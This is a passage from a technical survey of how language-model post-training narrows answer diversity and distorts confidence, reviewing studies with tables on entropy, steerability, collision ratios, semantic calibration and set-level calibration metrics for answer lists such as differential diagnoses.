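The one-word answers Parikh collected also lose the most diversity at supervised fine-tuning. He drew 20 answers per category at each stage and reported their entropy in bits. Raising two to the power of that entropy gives an effective number of answers.

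| Model family | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 15.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The base models wrote free continuations, which inflates the first column, so Parikh also examined the probabilities that each model gave to a short list of candidate answers. In 56–68% of categories, the base models already ranked first the answer that was most popular among 105 other language models, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise that share, though in the largest model it moved more probability onto the top answer. That shift resembles sharpening, even though no preference data was involved.

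*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares preference-tuning algorithms on another family of checkpoints. It measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each step, as models write stories. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop. DPO and PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF) caused similar further drops, while a version of DPO repeated in rounds preserved some of the breadth.

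### How much of the loss is wrong answers

A base model's outputs vary partly because many of them are wrong, so tuning can reduce diversity by removing errors. To separate this effect from other losses of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones. If part of the drop disappears when only correct outputs are counted, they attribute that part to the removal of errors.

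| Task | Share of the fall due to removing wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable format rules (IFEval) | 17% |
| Mathematics | 36–43% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | over 90% |

The rest of the loss is narrowing among correct outputs. In mathematics, correct outputs all reach the same final answer, so tuning reduces the variety of solutions, not the number of correct answer classes. This narrowing still affects what a user gains from repeated sampling. On grade-school problems, the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the final reasoning model on 93%, but the hit rate of 16 attempts was between 94% and 97% for every model. Taking the most frequent of the 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the reasoning model's by 0.4.

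Separating errors from valid alternatives is harder when only one answer is correct and nobody knows which. For the patient with four possible diagnoses, D is wrong 95% of the time, so a method that scores each output against the patient's actual disease would usually count losing D as removing an error, even though a clinician may still want D on the list.

### Whether context can bring the other answers back

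A narrow default matters less if a user can ask for the alternatives. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether this is still possible after one-sided training. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, each expressing one end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested each copy on new questions. They applied supervised fine-tuning to three models, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1.

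With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. They did so even when they had originally leaned the other way, and on topics left out of training. Their ability to follow explicit instructions to take the opposing side declined more slowly. By the end, Llama-3.1 picked the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question, even when instructed to take the other side. DPO and RLHF also made models harder to steer, especially with a weak penalty. Models stayed steerable for longer when they answered in their own words, but this eventually weakened too.

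Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which action expressed a given view, without asking them to adopt it. On most questions where steering failed, the model could also no longer identify the matching action. A little further training on identification alone raised both identification and steering from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and left most of the trained default in place. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks, but the models evidently regained the ability to give the other answer quickly.

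These experiments deliberately used a one-sided signal, whereas ordinary preference data mix many aims. They still show that testing with neutral prompts can miss part of the damage. Two models might both name only diagnosis A by default, but only one might give a good account of diagnosis D when asked to consider it.

### Tasks with a known target

A fall in diversity is a fault only if it moves the model further from the distribution it should have. The base model is a convenient baseline, but its distribution is not necessarily the right one. If the base model gave the four diagnoses equal probabilities, tuning that changed them to 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 would reduce diversity and improve the answers.

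West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. This task has a clear target, because every number should be equally likely. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at two sizes, with four tuned versions. The base model already favoured 7 slightly. The tuned versions' answers were roughly ten times further from uniform, or more, and Meta's own tuned version answered 7 most of the time.

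In a game of hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and an opponent who knew its probabilities searched the likeliest one. The net score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a perfectly random player would score 71. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51, the version after supervised fine-tuning 6, and the version after DPO −30. DPO had a large effect here because the opponent exploits any single hiding place the model favours. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the score only slightly, to −34.

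The tuned models did much better when they wrote ten numbers in one reply. At the larger size, three of the four used the numbers more evenly overall than the base model did. They did this by avoiding repeats, and their most common result was ten different numbers, which random draws would produce only about once in 650 sequences. Avoiding repeats is an error in a random process, but it is useful in an answer set such as a list of diagnoses, where a repeat adds nothing. Repeated sampling may therefore overstate the loss of diversity for a user who asks for a list.

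West and Potts also held four small poetry contests with human judges. Poems from the base model won on originality every time but never on pleasantness. The judges' overall preferences followed pleasantness more closely than originality. This fits the idea that raters favour familiar text, although contests on four topics are limited evidence.

### When a model is too diverse

For most questions the target is not uniform, and a model can miss it in either direction. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure both errors with the *collision probability*, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ the model's, the collision ratio is

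$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

The model repeats itself more than it should if the ratio is above 1, and spreads its answers too widely (*over-dispersion*) if it is below 1. The table shows the measure for the patient with four possible diagnoses.

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C, D | Collision probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 (the true ones) | 0.365 | 1 |
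| 0.80, 0.17, 0.02, 0.001 (sharpened) | 0.68 | 1.85 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 (reversed) | 0.365 | 1 |

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small Gemma and Qwen models on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the target was the spread of answers from real members of that group. Three of the models gave answers that varied too little, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth model's ratio was close to 1. They also tested the models on programming problems, where the target was the structural variety of accepted human solutions. Solutions from both Gemma models varied too little, and those from both Qwen models varied too much, with ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64.

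Supervised fine-tuning on human answers corrected both errors. After about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey, and on the programming problems the medians moved towards 1 from both sides. Fine-tuning on too little data could increase the error. For the Qwen model that started close to 1 on the surveys, the ratio rose to 2.2 on one of them before falling again.

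More data should help, because the gap between the two collision probabilities can be no larger than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$, and supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence when its examples come from the target. With limited data, random differences between training runs always raise the average collision probability. For example, if the target is 50/50 and one run learns 60/40 while another learns 40/60, both have a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Systematic error can raise or lower it, and a model that starts with very spread-out probabilities may remain too spread out.

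This is strong evidence against the view that language models are inevitably too narrow. We learn less from it about preference tuning, because all four models were already instruction-tuned assistants and the experiments compare them before and after further supervised fine-tuning. A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee good answers. The reversed distribution in the table has the right amount of diversity but gives A's probability to D. The bound avoids this problem only when the whole distribution approaches the target, which requires enough representative examples.

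*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a less successful attempt to use human examples. Training on teachers' writing, either by supervised fine-tuning or by DPO with the human text as the preferred answer, generally produced only small gains in the variety of teaching approaches. Supervised fine-tuning on essay feedback had a larger effect but overshot, since 41.5% of the tuned model's comments contained questions, compared with 27% of the human comments. The tuned model also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did.

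The Olmo 3 results are compatible with the theory behind the survey experiments. Examples from thousands of survey respondents can make a model's answers more varied, and examples from two other language models can make them less varied.

Choosing which distribution a model should match is a separate decision. Parikh compared models with earlier studies in which people named members of a category, and the models' most common answer had a larger share than the human one in 18 of 20 categories. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees but 31% of people's first answers. For countries, the most common human answer had the larger share, because the participants were American students and 66% of them named the United States. Few users in other countries would want a model to copy that distribution.

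Contested questions of value may have no true frequency of answers for a model to match. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers specify how often each view should appear, then maximize the usual RLHF objective while keeping the model close to those frequencies. The resulting model changes the balance between views but keeps RLHF's distribution of answers within each view. If RLHF alone would produce one view 98% of the time and the developer wants an even split, a constraint that weights RLHF's split and the developer's equally produces that view about 88% of the time.

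### When data and objective change together

Comparisons of public checkpoints rarely isolate the effect of a training objective, because the prompts, the source of the answers and the number of training steps usually change along with the loss function between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For this reason, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which also uses public OLMo-2-7B checkpoints, treats differences between stages as observational.

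The two lines of Olmo 3 use the same sequence of methods with different data but lose diversity at different stages, which suggests that data affect when diversity falls. The comparison does not isolate the effect of data, however. Supervised fine-tuning of the direct-answer line began from the fine-tuned reasoning model rather than the base model, so the line's 38-point loss at this stage is the net result of a steep fall and a partial recovery. DPO also used different preference pairs in the two lines and started from models with different amounts of diversity left, so there are several possible reasons why diversity fell by 23 points in one line and 4 in the other.

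The diversity lost in a stage also depends on how long the stage runs. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, next-token entropy was 0.184 at a moderately trained checkpoint and 0.024 after excessive supervised fine-tuning, which brought almost no gain in first-attempt accuracy. In a comparison that used the longer run, supervised fine-tuning would account for much more of the total loss, and later stages would have less diversity left to remove.

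Dierking and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the data from that of the objective, because they trained Llama-3.1 on the same questions, with the same favoured answers, by both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Both methods narrowed the range of answers the model gives by default and weakened steering, so either objective can have these effects when the data are one-sided. The experiments don't establish which method has the larger effects, because a given number of training steps doesn't push the model equally hard under both.

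## Comparisons before and after tuning: what happens to confidence

A model that gives the same diagnosis in all ten samples looks certain. If tuning produced that agreement without making the diagnosis more reliable, a user who treats agreement as evidence will trust the model too much. The extent of this problem depends on the kind of confidence, and language models have at least three kinds.

*Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the next piece of text. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the letter's probability is the model's confidence in that answer. *Agreement among samples* is the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. For the patient with four possible diagnoses, a model might put 0.95 on the letter for A, name A in 80 of 100 free-text samples and write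 that it is 70% sure.

Tuning can make both token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers overstate how likely an answer is to be correct. A simple correction fixes most of this problem for token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but agreement among free-text answers is harder to correct. There is much less evidence on how tuning affects stated confidence, partly because base models don't reliably answer questions about their own certainty.

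### Semantic calibration

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and group those with the same meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's *semantic confidence*, and the model gets the question right if that group matches the known answer. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris in any wording, 10 name Rome and 5 name Berlin, the confidence is 0.70. A model is *semantically calibrated* if the largest group is right for 70% of the questions with a confidence of 0.70, and likewise at every other level.

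This definition covers only the largest class. Two models that each name A half the time could both satisfy it, even if one names B 30% of the time and the other only 5%. The set-level confidence of the list "A, B" also depends on B's probability. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the probabilities of all the classes to be calibrated in general, so a semantically calibrated model may still be miscalibrated on lists. The definition also assumes one correct answer, so questions with several correct answers need other measures.

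### Why pretraining produces calibration

Pretraining minimizes *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that followed. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. A simple correction is to multiply the probability of every wording in the largest class by 0.64 on those questions, then rescale. This lowers confidence to 60% and reduces the average loss by about 0.023 per question.

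More generally, let $c$ be the confidence and $a$ the accuracy on questions with that confidence. Multiplying the largest class by $e^{\tau}$ and rescaling changes the average loss by

$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

The slope of this curve at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. A small negative $\tau$ therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and a small positive $\tau$ lowers it if the model is underconfident. Because the curve is convex, no adjustment of this kind helps when $c = a$. The model is therefore calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers the loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds for any rule for merging answers.

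The argument then depends on the assumption that pretraining finds every improvement the network can easily learn. Existing proofs cover only weaker versions. The assumption is plausible because it requires only that no easily learned correction remains, even if a better model is possible.

How easily the network can make the correction depends on how the model writes. To make all the wordings of "Paris" less likely, it must adjust its next-token probabilities before the city's name appears. Each token's adjusted probability is proportional to its original probability times $1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)g$, where $g$ is the chance that the answer will end up in the largest class if the model writes that token. After "The capital of France is", $g$ is close to 1 for "Paris" and close to 0 for "Rome". After an opening such as "It's", the answer is still undecided. The network can make the adjustment if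 it can estimate $g$ at every token, including the first, which requires predicting the model's own answer but not identifying the correct one.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument can still apply afterward. RLHF, DPO and RLVR optimize other objectives, which don't penalize overconfidence in the same way. In the earlier example of a checker that rewards correct diagnoses, a model that always named A earned more on average than one that matched the true probabilities. Preference tuning can also concentrate a model's answers on one option by amplifying small majorities among raters. The theory implies only that nothing in the reward objective maintains calibration, not that reward training must destroy it.

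### Tests on base and instruct models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two general-knowledge datasets, and each prompt included five example questions with answers. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many instruct models, which had been post-trained, were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

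An overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed one minus its accuracy, a limit it reaches if all its samples agree on every question. The error can therefore be as high as 0.40 for a model that is right on 60% of questions, but only 0.05 for one that is right on 95%, so a small error on easy questions is weak evidence that tuning left a model's confidence intact.

Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effect of DPO from that of supervised fine-tuning by comparing the base Mistral-7B model with a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after both. When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is fairly direct evidence that preference tuning makes agreement a worse measure of confidence, though it comes from a single 7B model. No similar comparison isolates the effect of RLVR.

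The researchers also tested the proposed cause. For five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this well, the original model was also well calibrated. The test covered 15 combinations of model and answer style, and most of those with large errors involved reasoning before the answer, so another effect of reasoning could produce the same pattern.

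### Reasoning before the answer

*Chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, made base models underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most frequent answer was almost always right but led the others by only a small margin. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the correct number and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, the confidence is 0.60, which is far too low when the most frequent answer to such questions is nearly always right.

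The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so it can't make the easy correction. Instruct models that reasoned first were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on a harder set made mostly of competition problems.

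Chain-of-thought reasoning can disrupt calibration without any preference tuning. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with a tuned assistant that reasons first would mix the effects of reasoning and tuning, which might partly cancel because they can act in opposite directions.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Confidence can also be useful for deciding which answers to check. This requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones, but the confidence values don't have to be accurate. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

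In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on the first 1,000 questions of the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets. They collected 12 answers to each question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. In one condition, the model answered a single phrasing of the question 12 times. In another, it answered six paraphrases twice each.

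| Dataset and phrasings | Base model, AUROC | Chat model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one phrasing | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| TriviaQA, six phrasings | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions, one phrasing | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| Natural Questions, six phrasings | 77.9% | 73.1% |

With one phrasing, the chat model's uncertainty was 8 to 10 points worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chat model had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the gap reflects both. Cox and colleagues call the AUROC a measure of calibration, but it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence score would leave the AUROC unchanged but could make calibration much worse.

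Paraphrasing closed about half the gap and had almost no effect on the base model. The chat model's answers depended more on how the question was worded. With two phrasings of each Natural Questions item, differences between phrasings accounted for 32.1% of the variation in the chat model's answers and 25.5% in the base model's, compared with about 16.7% expected if phrasing had no effect. Some of the agreement among a tuned model's samples is therefore specific to one wording of the question, and another wording might produce a different answer.

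### When all the samples agree

In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) looks at the extreme case in which every sample seems to mean the same thing. The comparisons below use 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Liu drew ten answers to each question and grouped them by how many pairs of adjacent letters they shared.

| Model and stage | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
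|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, finished assistant | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr (Mistral-7B after DPO) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that DPO, not supervised fine-tuning, causes the collapse. The Zephyr figures give this only modest support. With 200 questions, a rise from 1.5% to 4.0% means five more questions, and supervised fine-tuning reduced the average number of groups about as much as DPO did. For Tülu 3, the final version has slightly more groups than the fine-tuned one, but its last step combines DPO with RLVR. The largest change is in Qwen3-14B, but the cause is unknown because there is no public version between the base model and the finished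 assistant. The results show that the training recipe matters a great deal, since the three finished models range from 0.5% to 28.5%.

The rates also depend heavily on the grouping method. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, Liu found a single group of answers for 40% of questions when comparing letter pairs and 79% when comparing embeddings. On the 200-question subset, letter pairs gave 28.5%, while three classifiers that check whether answers imply each other gave only 6–9%. Liu describes the letter-pair method as the most conservative, but these classifiers gave lower rates.

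Grouping answers by shared letter pairs can also merge answers that conflict. Liu's rule groups two answers if they share at least 40% of their distinct letter pairs. "The most likely diagnosis is appendicitis" and "the most likely diagnosis is pancreatitis" share about 63%, so the rule would treat two different diseases as one answer. The maximum answer length also affects grouping. In a 50-question test of Qwen3-14B, raising it from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the single-group rate from 32% to 8%.

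A measure of uncertainty based on the number and size of answer groups gives a score of zero to every question whose answers all fall into one group, so among these questions it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. This follows from how the measure is defined. The experiment shows how often answers fall into one group, subject to the doubts about grouping.

Token probabilities still helped a little in detecting errors on those questions. Liu measured *token entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and obtained an AUROC of 60%, compared with 50% for agreement. Over all 790 questions, token entropy scored 60% and agreement 55%, so neither detected errors well. Tuning also reduces token entropy. In the Zephyr series, it fell from 1.18 in the base model to 1.06 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after DPO.

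TruthfulQA is an unusual test of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues expect even base models to be miscalibrated on it, because a model trained to imitate ordinary text will often repeat popular misconceptions confidently. A tuned model that gives the same wrong answer ten times may have learned its confidence from that text rather than from raters.

### What a higher temperature can repair

Some of the damage that tuning does to token probabilities is reversible. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected an RLHF model's miscalibration on multiple-choice questions. A temperature of $T$ raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so a temperature of 2.5 would exactly undo tuning that had raised the original probabilities to the power 2.5.

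For the patient with four possible diagnoses, the earlier sharpening raised the probabilities to the power of 3, so a temperature of 3 would exactly reverse it. A temperature of 2.5 comes close, giving probabilities of 0.54, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.03 instead of the original 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

A single temperature can correct the model's confidence on every question only if tuning sharpened all the answer distributions by about the same amount. It also can't restore the original order of the answers. If tuning has moved a wrong diagnosis above the right one, no positive temperature will reverse them, although raising the temperature makes the model less confident in the wrong diagnosis.

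Calibration is harder to repair in free text, because the temperature affects every token. Suppose a correct answer takes 20 tokens, and at each step the right token has a probability of 0.99 and a single wrong token has 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model writes the whole answer correctly 82% of the time. At 2.5, the probability of each right token falls to 0.86, and the model writes the whole answer correctly only 5% of the time.

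Milder changes in temperature show the same trade-off. Cox and colleagues found that temperature changes that improved GPT-3.5's AUROC also lowered its accuracy, whereas sampling over paraphrases improved AUROC without lowering accuracy. Higher temperatures also don't reliably bring back other answers. In Liu's test on 50 questions with five samples each, all five answers fell into a single group for 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and still did for 38% at 1.5.

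Another option is to correct the confidence scores afterwards without changing the answers. Liu applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to observed accuracy, to the token entropies on TruthfulQA. The ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.021, but the Brier score improved only from 0.285 to 0.247. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.546, the overall accuracy, would have produced a Brier score of 0.248, so the corrected scores were well calibrated but barely more informative than the overall accuracy.

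### Stated confidence

When Liu asked a tuned model whether its own TruthfulQA answers were true, it judged 89.7% of them true, although only 41.9% were correct. The AUROC of these judgments was 43%, worse than chance, compared with 61% on grade-school mathematics. The model gave true-or-false judgments rather than percentages, and the study had no base model for comparison, so the results don't establish that tuning caused the overconfidence.

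Stated confidence may not change in the same way as the other two kinds. Liu cites earlier research in which instruction tuning improved stated confidence, and limits the paper's claim to sampling-based methods. A model writes a percentage as ordinary text, and training can change how it writes that percentage without changing how varied its answers are. Some developers therefore reward models directly for stating calibrated probabilities.

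## How to measure whether an answer set is calibrated

Semantic calibration concerns only a model's most frequent answer. Someone who uses a whole list also needs to know how much to trust the other entries and how likely the list is to contain a correct answer. These require separate measures, and neither shows how many correct answers the model left out.

### The confidence of each listed answer

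Suppose a model lists $K$ answers and gives answer $i$ a confidence of $q_i$. Let $c_i$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Puri and colleagues extend the Brier score to the whole list by averaging the squared errors:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (q_i - c_i)^2$$

*Pooled ECE* is the expected calibration error of the listed answers from all the questions taken together.

Pooling answers across ranks can hide calibration errors that cancel out. Suppose a model writes 100 lists of two answers and gives every answer a confidence of 0.4. If 60 of the top answers and 20 of the second answers are correct, accuracy is 80/200, or 0.4, so the pooled ECE is zero even though the model is underconfident in its top answers and overconfident in its second answers. The mean Brier score is sensitive to these errors. It is 0.24 here, but would be 0.20 if the model gave its top answers a confidence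 of 0.6 and its second answers 0.2.

Calibration can be checked separately at each rank in an answer set. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) defines such a check for classifiers, which assign a score to every label on a fixed list. When a classifier's second-highest score is 0.2, its second choice should be right 20% of the time. The paper also adds up the highest few scores and compares the total with how often the true label is among those choices. A classifier whose whole probability distribution is calibrated passes both tests. A language model's list is harder to check because the model gives no score to the answers it omits.

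### The confidence of the whole set

Set-level confidence, the probability that a list contains at least one correct answer, should match the hit rate. *Set ECE* measures the mismatch as ordinary ECE does, but uses lists instead of single answers and the hit rate instead of accuracy.

Models usually write a confidence for each answer but none for the list, so the evaluator has to combine them. Puri and colleagues use two formulas. If only one answer can be correct, the confidences add up:

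$$q_{\text{set}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i$$

If several answers can be correct, they use

$$q_{\text{set}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{K} (1 - q_i)$$

In the product formula, $1 - q_i$ is the probability that answer $i$ is wrong. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every answer is wrong only if the answers are independent, meaning that learning whether one is correct does not change the probability that another is. Competing diagnoses are not independent, because if the patient has A, then B, C and D are wrong. The table applies both formulas to the patient with four possible diagnoses, whose true probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

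| List | Sum | Product formula | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The model that produced these lists has exactly the right probabilities, but an evaluator who used the product formula would report that it was underconfident by 0.15 for the two-item list and 0.28 for the full list.

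The product formula can also overestimate set-level confidence. If two medical tests are each appropriate with probability 0.9, it gives a 0.99 chance that at least one is appropriate. But if both tests suit exactly the same patients, the chance is only 0.90. In general, the individual confidences show only that set-level confidence lies between the largest of them and their sum. Some of a reported set ECE may therefore come from the formula rather than the model. Asking the model directly how likely its list is to contain a correct answer would avoid this problem.

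The sum formula also allows a check that needs no answer key. If a question has four options and exactly one is correct, a model's confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) runs this check twice, first presenting each option as the model's own answer and then as the user's. Models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. A model that writes a list is judging its own answers, so each confidence may be too high, and these errors accumulate when the confidences are added.

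Confidences that add up to 1 can still be wrong. Puri and colleagues tested models on trivia questions with one correct answer each, after removing some of the background text needed to find it. The models tended to write confidences that summed to 1, although fewer than 30% of their three-answer lists contained the correct answer. A calibrated model would have assigned most of the probability to answers it hadn't listed. Even for a model trained to state calibrated confidences, the set ECE was 0.44, about twice the pooled ECE of 0.21. Overconfidence adds up across competing answers, so a model that is overconfident by 0.15 in each of three answers is overconfident by 0.45 in the whole list.

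### One published answer set

In one example from Puri and colleagues, a 61-year-old man has a fever and stabbing chest pain and is coughing up blood. He is underweight and has heart failure and chronic lung disease. The model, which was trained with rewards for correctness and calibration rather than with preference tuning, listed three diagnoses. The DDXPlus dataset gives nine reference diagnoses for him: pneumonia, tuberculosis, a lung tumour, bronchitis, a heart attack, acid reflux, pericarditis, stable angina, and unstable angina.

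| Model's diagnosis | Confidence | In the reference list? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.45 | No | 0.2025 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | Yes | 0.4225 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.20 | Yes | 0.6400 |

The mean Brier score is 0.42, which is poor, since a confidence of 0.5 for every answer would have scored 0.25. The set counts as a hit, with a set precision of 2/3 and a set recall of 2/9. Its set-level confidence is 1.00 by the sum and $1 - 0.55 \times 0.65 \times 0.80 = 0.714$ by the product formula.

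Puri and colleagues count every reference diagnosis as correct, so they use the product formula for this dataset. But the model's three confidences add up to exactly 1, as they would if exactly one of the three diagnoses had to be correct. Under the scoring rule, each confidence should be the probability that the diagnosis is in the reference list, so the confidences should add up, on average, to the number of correct answers in the model's lists. Here they add up to 1, but two of the answers are correct. One patient can't establish miscalibration, but the mismatch suggests that the model may have reported a different probability from the one the evaluator scored.

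The seven diagnoses the model left out don't affect the Brier score. If the reference list had contained only pneumonia and tuberculosis, set recall would have been 2/2 instead of 2/9, while the mean Brier score, set precision and both set-level confidences would have stayed the same. Calibration of the listed answers doesn't reflect omitted ones, so an evaluator has to measure set recall separately. The length of the model's list also limits recall, because three diagnoses can cover at most a third of this patient's reference list.

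Omissions are easier to detect when only one answer is correct. One minus the sum of the confidences is then the probability the model assigns to unlisted answers. Comparing set-level confidence with the hit rate tests whether that probability is right. When several answers are correct, a list can be almost certain to contain one of them and still miss most of the others.

### Ranked lists without probabilities

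Many lists rank their answers but give no confidences. An evaluator can still measure the accuracy at each rank and how the hit rate grows as the list gets longer. If a model lists A, B, C and D for many patients with the findings from the earlier example, its accuracy by rank is 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and its hit rate grows from 50% for A alone to 100% for all four.

When a question has one correct answer and the list has no repeats, the hit rate at each list length is the sum of the accuracies up to that rank. For AMIE, the diagnostic model that McDuff and colleagues tested, the top-ten hit rate was 59%. The first answer contributed 29 percentage points, and the other nine added just over three points each on average. If the order is informative, accuracy should fall with rank. The hit rate levels off when further answers are no longer correct.

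When a question has several correct answers, the accuracies of the individual answers no longer add up to the hit rate, and set precision and the number of correct answers are more useful measures. When Puri and colleagues trained models to list two, three, four or five diagnoses, the share correct fell from 0.78 for two to 0.62 for five. Multiplying by list length gives about 1.6 correct diagnoses for two entries and 3.1 for five. (The paper labels the shares as numbers of correct answers, but its graph shows the number rising with list length.) The longer lists contained more errors but also more of the diagnoses a doctor would want to consider.

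Accuracy by rank can substitute for missing confidences. If the third-place entry was right for 15% of past questions, a user could give every new third-place entry a confidence of 0.15. These confidences would be right on average for similar questions, but the same for an easy case and a hard one. Accuracy by rank also doesn't show sharpening that leaves the order intact, as in the earlier example of the four diagnoses.

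### Sampled sets and written lists

Duplicates make sampled answer sets hard to compare with written lists. Puri and colleagues sampled a model trained to give single answers 30 times per patient and got only about four different diagnoses on average. They conclude that pooled and set-level calibration scores shouldn't be compared between sampled sets and written lists, because the scores depend on set size.

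Suppose a user draws three samples for the patient with four possible diagnoses, and all three give diagnosis A with a confidence of 0.50. Adding the confidences gives 1.50, which cannot be a probability, and the product formula gives 0.875. Both results are wrong because three copies of one answer have the same chance of being right as one copy, which is 0.50.

Merging the duplicates corrects the confidence but leaves a set with only one answer. The set-level confidence and hit rate are both 0.50, so the set ECE is zero. A written list of A, B and C with the true probabilities also has a set ECE of zero, but its confidence and hit rate are both 0.95, so it contains the right disease for almost twice as many patients.

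Puri and colleagues therefore compare the two kinds of set only on the calibration of a single answer, using the top entry of each written list and one answer picked at random from each sampled set. Evaluators can still compare hit rate and set recall if they merge duplicates and report how many answers or how much text each method needed.

### When several correct answers look like doubt

Agreement among samples is a popular measure of confidence because it doesn't require the model to write probabilities. It assumes that a model that knows the answer will keep repeating it. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example where this fails. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model says acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples, so agreement is 0.90. Asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it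 says acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times. Eighteen of the 20 samples are again correct, but agreement is only 0.30 for acetaminophen and 0.60 for ibuprofen.

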